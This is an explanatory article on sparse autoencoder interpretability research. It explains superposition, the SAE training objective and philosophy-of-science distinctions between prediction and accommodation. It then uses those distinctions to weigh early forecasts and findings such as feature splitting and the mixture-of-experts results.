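# Novel predictions and unanticipated confirmations in sparse autoencoder research

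## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what makes a prediction count

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their answers. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs to find parts of a model that respond to a single landmark, match similar parts across separately trained models, and change a model's behaviour by turning one part up. Many of them take these results as support for a theory of how neural networks store concepts. How much support the results give depends on what people expected before looking, and on whether someone who rejected the theory would have expected the same. Philosophers of science have argued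 for almost two centuries about how to judge such support, and their distinctions apply to this field with little change.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block whose units are called neurons. For each token, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers also study the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all components up to a given layer.

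Interpreting such a network by labeling its neurons one by one often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

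The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) state in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Activity along one of these directions registers faintly along others, which is called interference. This does little harm if only a few concepts are present at a time, and earlier work on toy models had shown that training can produce such an arrangement.

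Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because directions that outnumber the neurons cannot each have a neuron to themselves. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

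Superposition is also less widely accepted than it was. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread its canonical examples. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

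Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older observations, because a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One of their neurons adds "John" both when the text concerns the Gospel writer and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) studied 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger total number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Superposition is therefore best treated as a hypothesis still under test.

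### The autoencoder

If superposition holds, interpreting an activation vector requires finding the few directions that produced it. A long list of numbers generally can't be recovered from a shorter one, but recovery becomes possible when most entries in the long list are zero. The sparse autoencoder relies on this.

Let **x** be an activation vector with *D* entries, and let the dictionary have *F* features, with *F* usually much larger than *D*. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, the encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

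$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a learned list of *D* weights, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and *b*ᵢ is a learned constant called a bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

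The vector **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, **b**ᵈᵉᶜ is another learned bias, and the hat on **x** marks a reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here *x*ⱼ is entry *j* of the vector, and the double bars around **d**ᵢ stand for its length. The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser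 code. Bricken and colleagues used a slightly different version of these equations, with directions of length one and the decoder's bias subtracted from the input, and later researchers have varied the nonlinearity and the penalty.

This example uses a dictionary small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. The labels and numbers are invented. All biases are zero, and each feature's encoder weights equal its direction. The input is **x** = (−1.12, 1.66).

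| Feature | Direction | Direction · **x** | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | (1, 0) | −1.12 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Korean text | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.66 | 0 |

Only one feature is active. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 2 and returns (−1.2, 1.6), which differs from the input by 0.08 and 0.06. The squared error is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss for this input is 0.21. The first number in the vector is polysemantic on its own, because it goes up for citations and down for both HTTP requests and Korean text.

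The same dictionary does worse when two concepts occur together. If citations and HTTP requests both occur at strength 1, their directions add up to (0.4, 0.8). The encoder picks out the right pair but gives each an activation of only 0.4, because the two directions partly cancel. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps are smaller, but the example shows why the method needs data that is already sparse.

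The loss does not refer to human concepts or to what the model does next with the activations. Bricken and colleagues noticed that because training makes no use of a feature's effect on the model's output, researchers can use that effect to check the feature. But the loss does include a sparsity penalty, so finding that few features are active on each token confirms only that the training worked.

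### Prediction, accommodation and use

In the older philosophical literature, a prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is a consequence that was already verified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over their relative worth to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the 1840s. Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought that such successful predictions impress only the ignorant.

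Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) names many thinkers sympathetic to Whewell's intuition, from Leibniz to Kuhn, and gives its best-known illustration. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both assert the same sequence, but almost anyone would trust the second person about toss 100, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than some unknown but reliable method.

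Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, turned this intuition into a standard for whole research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a programme as having a hard core of claims that its members protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results go wrong. Lakatos allows such adjustments, but he calls a series of theories theoretically progressive only if each new one predicts "some novel, hitherto unexpected fact", and empirically progressive only if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. The novel fact must be improbable, or even forbidden, given earlier knowledge. If we already know that swan A is white, we make no progress by proposing that all swans are white and then finding that swan B is white too. Training a sparse autoencoder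 on one more model and finding a dictionary with nameable features can easily be the same kind of repetition.

The orbit of Mercury suggests that a predicted fact need not be new in time. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the sun, shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain. By Lakatos's count, astronomers accepted this as an anomaly eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. The shift had therefore long been known when Einstein's general theory of relativity yielded the right orbit. If only facts discovered after a theory counted as predictions, Einstein would get no credit for this one. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that he should, because he had not used Mercury's behaviour to construct the theory. Later philosophers called this property use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it.

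John Worrall took the idea further by asking when using a result to build a theory weakens the support that the result gives. Many theories have a core that leaves certain quantities open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits, and the completed theory will then fit the fringes perfectly. But the fit supports the completed theory only if the wave theory itself has independent support. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to derive the result of a different experiment, that result supports the core as well. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall argues that it matters whether anyone needed the result to arrive at the theory, and explicitly denies that the order in which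 theory and evidence arrive matters. An SAE also has open quantities, above all the dictionary size *F* and the penalty weight λ. A researcher who tries several sizes and keeps the one with the most nameable features has used nameability to set a parameter, and cannot then cite the fineness of those features as evidence that the model itself uses units of that size.

A third view is that it doesn't even matter whether the data were used to build the hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other good grounds for it, and those grounds account for the apparent advantage. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions cannot affect a theory's standing, since its content is the same whoever thought of it and why. Colin Howson gave the example of an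 urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws strongly support this hypothesis even though it was built from them.

Methodologists on most sides seem to accept the logical point, and they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Someone who could see every assumption, adjustable quantity and discarded attempt behind a theory would not need to know when a prediction was made. Readers of published research can rarely see all of this, so for them a dated forecast is good indirect evidence that nobody adjusted the theory to fit the result. Even some firm opponents of predictivism accept this weaker claim.

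### Why rivals matter

Lakatos described tests as "three-cornered fights between rival theories and experiment". Probability theory makes this idea exact. The likelihood ratio, P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | *R*), is the probability of a result *E* if the hypothesis under test *H* is true, divided by its probability if a rival *R* is true. Multiplying the earlier odds on *H* against *R* by this ratio gives the new odds.

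Suppose *H* is the claim that a language model computes with the kind of sparse features an SAE is trained to find, and *R* is the claim that the model has no such features and the SAE only picks up clusters of similar text. The probabilities here are invented for illustration, and *H* and *R* start at even odds.

| Result | P(result \| *H*) | P(result \| *R*) | Ratio | New probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
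| People can name most features | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A specific, unlikely effect appears | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| The same effect fails to appear | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% |

Nameable features are more likely under *H* than the unlikely effect is, but finding them barely changes the odds, because clusters of similar text would have had names too. If five more models show the same result, the ratio should not be multiplied in again for each one, because whatever made the result likely under *R* in one model probably makes it likely in the others. Failures must also be counted, as the bottom row shows, because a test that could have raised the probability to 91% must be able to lower it.

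The same scheme covers accommodation. If *H* is loose enough to allow ten outcomes equally, it gives each a probability of 0.1. After the event, its defenders can adopt the version of *H* that makes the observed outcome certain, but the ratio for *H* itself should still use 0.1. As the logical critics point out, the calculation doesn't depend on when the outcome was observed. It does require knowing how loose the theory was beforehand.

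On real data, the choice of baseline can change whether a result favours SAEs. Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs partly because they believed that circuits, the small sets of units behind a particular behaviour, are sparse only when described in features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's output as the neuron baseline. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100, and a better way to score each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits. Around 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. At least on this task, then, small circuits in SAE features are weak evidence that features rather than neurons are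 the right units.

### Four labels

Four terms keep these distinctions apart, and the history of physics supplies a case of each.

| Label | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | A statement of an expected result, published before anyone observed it | Halley's calculation of a comet's return |
| Use-novel result | A result that played no part in building the theory or method it supports, whenever it became known | Mercury's orbit, for Einstein's theory |
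| Unanticipated finding | A result that nobody had stated or derived beforehand | Mercury's orbit, when astronomers first found it at odds with Newton |
| Accommodation | Adjusting or extending a theory after a result so that it fits | Setting the wavelength of sodium light from its fringes |

Mercury appears twice because each label describes how a result relates to a particular theory at a particular time. An unanticipated finding is use-novel for a theory if it later turns out to follow from that theory without any adjustment, but it counts as accommodation if the theory's defenders have to add an assumption to explain it. A dated forecast that comes true is normally use-novel too, though it may still be weak evidence if it was vague or if everyone expected the same result. Only "dated forecast" and "unanticipated finding" are mutually exclusive. It is harder to establish that a finding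 was unanticipated, because someone may have expected it without publishing that expectation.

A surprising finding may be due to chance if researchers looked at many possibilities. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With so many pairs, some were bound to look strong by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same danger in interpretability research. It cites a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon, and it recommends testing interpretations against explicit alternative hypotheses. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 4,096 features, so anyone who browses them and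 reports the most striking may also be reporting chance patterns.

Testing on new data solves this problem, because a description of what a feature or neuron supposedly responds to also predicts how it will respond to text that played no part in suggesting the description. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in this way. A judge model given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test was to write new text from the description, and some of that text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

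## Forecasts on record before the first language-model dictionaries

Sparse dictionaries are older than large language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained one on small patches of natural photographs. Its elements resembled short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Neuroscientists usually think of the neurons as the sparse code and the input as the dense signal. Interpretability researchers instead treat a network's neurons as the dense signal and look for a sparse code behind them.

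Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (not the group behind the 2026 circuit study) had already looked for such a code in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language system. They proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that all words share a set of "atoms of discourse", with only a few active in each word. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) at first traced the idea of superposition to studies of polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues later revised the web version to credit Arora's group with the earliest mention they knew of in artificial neural networks. Researchers therefore already had some reason to expect sparse structure when they turned to the activations of language models.

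### How a toy network packs in extra features

Nobody knows which features a real network uses, so Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, invented some. Each input **x** in their main experiment is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then restore it:

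$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the network's direction for feature *i*, and *W*ᵀ uses the same directions to recover the features. The importance *I*ᵢ is the weight on feature *i*'s error in the loss. Unlike an SAE, which is wide in the middle, this network is narrow there because it models the packing that an SAE is supposed to undo.

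Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the *m* most important features, however sparse they are, but with it the result depends on sparsity. In one series of experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the top five each got a dimension. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually all the features shared dimensions.

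The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active, and let the main feature have importance 1 and the extra one importance *I*. The network can ignore the extra feature and always output its average value, or it can store the two in opposite directions. In the second arrangement it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Leaving aside finer adjustments of the weights and biases, the expected losses are

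$$L_{\text{ignore}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right), \qquad L_{\text{share}} = \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}$$

For two equally important features (*I* = 1) this gives:

| How often each feature is active | Loss if the extra feature is ignored | Loss if the two share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at *p* = 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). Storing an extra feature one tenth as important as the main one therefore lowers the loss only if the extra feature is active less than 16% of the time. The best solution switches abruptly at the point where the losses are equal, and Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

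Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic packing results from an early draft, and their comments appear with the paper. The details of the jump were less robust. Redwood found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found that the best weights change smoothly in some places. He also found an arrangement the original team had missed, in which both features point the same way.

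### What the toy results implied for real networks

Elhage and colleagues said how far they expected each result to carry over. *Softmax Linear Units*, which many of the same researchers had published three months earlier, adds an expectation about important features.

| Expectation | Strength as stated |
|---|---|
| The activations of an ordinary network have an overcomplete sparse basis (more directions than dimensions, few active at once), which sparse coding could find | Follows if superposition is true; a fairly standard problem in principle, very difficult for large models |
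| Especially important features get neurons of their own | "Might", in June 2022; a tendency in toy networks unless features are very sparse |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | "We should expect" it |
| Superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, occur in real networks | "Likely to generalize" |
| Superposition helps to explain adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors | "Perhaps" likely to generalize |
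| Features form regular geometric shapes, and learning proceeds in sudden jumps | "Much more uncertain" |

SAE research rests on the expectation in the top row, a forecast that was recorded at a known date but was imprecise. Elhage and colleagues did not say how many features a given layer would have or how anyone would recognize the right basis. They listed the unknown number of features among the difficulties, and thought the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. An SAE returns a dictionary for any data it receives, so confirmation had to come from what the features did, not from obtaining a dictionary.

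The expectation about important features is just as loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wrote that most features would have to share neurons, and expected the pressure towards superposition to be stronger still in places such as the residual stream, where nothing ties features to individual neurons. *Toy Models* supplied a mechanism, using a network with 40 neurons that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The neurons for the most important features tended to respond to one feature each, but when features were very sparse, each active just 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The number of dedicated neurons to expect in a real model therefore depends on the sparsity and importance of its features, and the paper lists estimating both as an open question. Cammarata's figure of 90% of neuron poles with one main job is compatible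 with this forecast, but a figure of 10% would be too.

The geometric shapes surprised Elhage and colleagues, who found them in toy networks. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average share of a dimension per feature tended to stick at 1 and at ½. Individual features clustered at particular fractions of a dimension: ¾ for the corners of a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an opposite pair, and ⅖ for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then connected the pattern to a known physics problem, spreading charges over a sphere. They thought there was a good chance that the pattern was partly peculiar to their toy network, so the absence of this geometry in a language model would not count against them.

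Later sections cover two other expectations. One was that competitive models without superposition might be possible, which Anthropic's researchers gave up on in 2023. The other was a 2020 claim that different networks learn the same features.

### Agreement with what researchers already knew

Elhage and colleagues cited four observations about real networks to show that their toy networks were realistic: polysemantic neurons exist, they often occur in the same layer as monosemantic ones, they are more common in later layers of InceptionV1, and neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are extremely polysemantic. The agreement counts as accommodation in this report's terms, because the researchers knew all four observations before they built the toy model and the superposition hypothesis had arisen to explain polysemantic neurons.

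In the last two observations, polysemanticity rises with depth in the image model but is extreme at the very start of the language model. Elhage and colleagues explained the first pattern by supposing that later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. They explained the second by supposing that the first layer distinguishes the meanings of a single token in different languages, which would also be rare. Both suggestions are reasonable, but nobody had measured the sparsity of the features in either model, so the theory could have fitted the opposite patterns equally well by assuming different sparsities.

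Many neurons in the absolute-value network had one strong "primary" feature and several weak ones, so their highest activations looked clean and their lower ones mixed. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, but nothing suggests that anyone designed the network to reproduce it, so the resemblance comes closer to a use-novel result.

A riskier test concerned the linear representation hypothesis, on which SAEs also depend. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations, but only with a nonlinear probe (a small network trained to extract the information). Linear probes failed, which counted against the hypothesis. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, suggested that the model might represent the board linearly in terms of different features. Neel Nanda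 had the same idea independently and found that the model linearly represents whether a square holds "my colour" or "the opponent's colour", rather than black or white. Changing the activations along the corresponding directions made the model play moves that were legal on the altered board. In a comment included in the web version of *Toy Models*, Nanda calls Olah's suggestion an informal pre-registered prediction.

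Changing the list of features had a new consequence that could have turned out false, and the evidence at the time suggested that it was false. The episode therefore supports the theory better than the four observations about polysemantic neurons do, even though changing the list after a failed test is a typical way to protect a theory. Its weakness as a dated forecast is that Nanda wrote his account of the prediction after the result.

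### Correlated features and feature splitting

*Toy Models* does not predict feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. But its experiments on features that occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals, could look like an anticipation of it.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network represents correlated features in perpendicular directions if it has room, and side by side if it doesn't. With even less room, it merges two features *a* and *b* into the single direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 and discards the difference between them. They showed this merging with three correlated pairs in two dimensions. When the features were active at most 5% of the time, all six had separate directions, arranged in a hexagon. Between about 5% and 15%, one pair merged, then a second, and from about 25% all three did.

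This resembles feature splitting in reverse, but it concerns how the network stores features, not the size of a dictionary trained on it later. Once the network has discarded the difference between *a* and *b*, no dictionary can recover it from those activations. The side-by-side arrangement is more relevant, because a small dictionary could represent two neighbouring directions as one feature and a larger dictionary could represent them as two. Elhage and colleagues could have drawn this conclusion in 2022 but did not. They did mention earlier work in which the vectors for related items "split" apart, but that happened during a network's training.

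### The interim report of December 2022

The first explicit expectations about dictionary size came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained SAEs on these activations and scored each dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities, which equal 1 for identical directions.

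With a suitable penalty weight, the SAEs recovered the true features almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, because an SAE might have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions. But they also pointed to a textbook proof that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover such features, so the result does not qualify as unanticipated.

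For real models, where the true features are unknown, they reasoned that two sufficiently large dictionaries should agree, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A dictionary that is too small should learn only the most common features, or combinations of features that are probably correlated. One that is too large should learn the true features and fill its remaining entries with dead units or duplicates. This reasoning is the closest thing to a dated forecast of feature splitting, because it implies that merged features will separate as the dictionary grows. It also implies that splitting will stop at the right size, beyond which a larger dictionary should learn nothing new.

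On a small six-layer language model, Conjecture's researchers did not find the signs that a dictionary was the right size. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The researchers suggested that the dictionaries might have been too small or insufficiently trained, the data might have been noisy, or the model might have had no consistent set of true features. Taken at face value, the lack of dead units implied that the model had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, but the researchers called this very weak evidence. In a later comment, Sharkey regretted publishing the number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. When the group tried a tiny model with 64 neurons per MLP layer in April 2023, the plots looked much more like those from the artificial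 data. The 2022 result therefore can't be counted as an early observation of feature splitting, though endless splitting would also have caused dictionaries of different sizes to learn different features.

### Tests of the mixture-of-experts forecast

A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons of an MLP layer into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition, in which features share neurons, is useful because most features are rarely active, while an ordinary network computes every neuron for every token. They expected a mixture-of-experts model to benefit less from superposition, because it doesn't compute the experts it leaves out and can therefore have more specialized neurons. This expectation is among the easiest in *Toy Models* to check, since it gives the direction of a difference between two kinds of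 model that companies were already building.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the forecast in toy networks of the 2022 design. They compared an ordinary network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to versions that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features each dimension carried. The ordinary network reconstructed its inputs somewhat better, with a loss lower by 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap closed as the number of experts grew. The sharp phase changes seen in the ordinary network disappeared in the versions with experts. Elhage and colleagues had argued only informally that the forecast follows from the toy model's assumptions. The experiment shows that it does, but can't show that real models share those assumptions.

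In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers on 12 language models to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, from between 1 and 64 neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, one should be enough. A single neuron often worked almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in ordinary models, where the classifiers needed more neurons. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, gave cleaner results than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. Total size does not explain the difference between mixture-of-experts and ordinary models. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of parameters, even though OLMoE uses only a seventh of its parameters on each token.

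The 2022 forecast came true in the direction stated, more than three years later and in models not used in making it. It is less clear how much this supports superposition. Herbst and colleagues inferred superposition from how well single neurons match concepts, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For each concept they also kept the best-scoring layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best-scoring expert, so those models had many more neurons to choose from. They tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. A neuron that receives a narrow selection of text has fewer unrelated things to respond to, so someone who rejected superposition could also have expected cleaner neurons.

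## The first dictionaries of 2023 and the discovery of feature splitting

Conjecture's interim report had left open whether an SAE could find units in a language model that are easier to interpret than its neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported that it could in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), and Bricken and colleagues reported the same in October. Both groups expected to find more features than dimensions because they started from the superposition hypothesis.

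### Small open models and a one-layer transformer

Cunningham and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey of the Conjecture team, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored features with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. GPT-4 writes a description of the feature based on passages that activate it. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict how active the feature is on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

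Many of the descriptions were rough. The first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In the early layers, the average feature still scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions, or directions from two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. But by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the features were hardly better than the alternatives.

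Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. If a text mentions Alice and Bob and then has Alice give a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers replaced Bob with another name, recorded the feature activations in one layer, and copied them, a few at a time, into a run on the original text. They had to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered text. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components. The researchers had trained the dictionaries on general text rather than on this task, so the result is use-novel.

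The group had more trouble with MLP layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active often enough to score. Bricken and colleagues also concentrated on an MLP layer, but in a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that they had trained on 100 billion tokens of public text. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with at most 50 million in the Pythia experiments. During training, they also revived dead features by pointing them at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

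They trained dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 features to 131,072, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of those 4,096 features, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, and they left both groups out of their analysis. When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

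Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each score, out of 14, reflected how well a single explanation fitted both the text that activated a unit and the tokens it made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

The researchers checked whether the SAE had achieved this by picking out the model's few neurons that already responded to a single concept. One feature, which responds to Arabic script, has a direction in which 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are all negative. The researchers also looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for one neuron. Neel Nanda replicated the main results on another one-layer model and found that about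 4% of features corresponded to a single neuron, another 4% to between two and ten, and the remaining 92% to many more. Nanda was surprised that the features were spread across so many neurons. Superposition predicts that features share neurons, but nobody had quantified the extent.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

Both groups had hoped to find interpretable features of this kind, and an SAE might find them in the text itself, whether or not the model uses them. The best test in the work of Bricken and colleagues compares the text that activates a feature with the feature's effect on the model's output.

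Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In a one-layer model, the MLP's activations reach the logits through fixed matrices. Leaving out a normalization step, each unit of activation of feature *i* changes the logits by

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, *W*_down maps the neurons' activations into the residual stream, and *W*_unembed maps the residual stream to logits. Neither matrix appears in the SAE's loss, so replacing both with random numbers after recording the activations would leave the dictionary unchanged. If the list **v**ᵢ gives higher values to tokens that fit the feature's description, the SAE cannot have been trained to produce this match.

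Arabic script is convenient for such a test because a computer can recognize it from the character codes, without human judgment. It makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, a share more than 600 times as large. The second share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5.

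The feature also stays inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", where another Arabic feature is active instead. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the 2023 paper, gives three possible reasons for the weak activations on other text. The character codes may be an imperfect guide, since Arabic text shares spaces and punctuation with other scripts. The small model may not reliably identify the kind of text it is processing. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that concepts without their own feature weakly activate other features.

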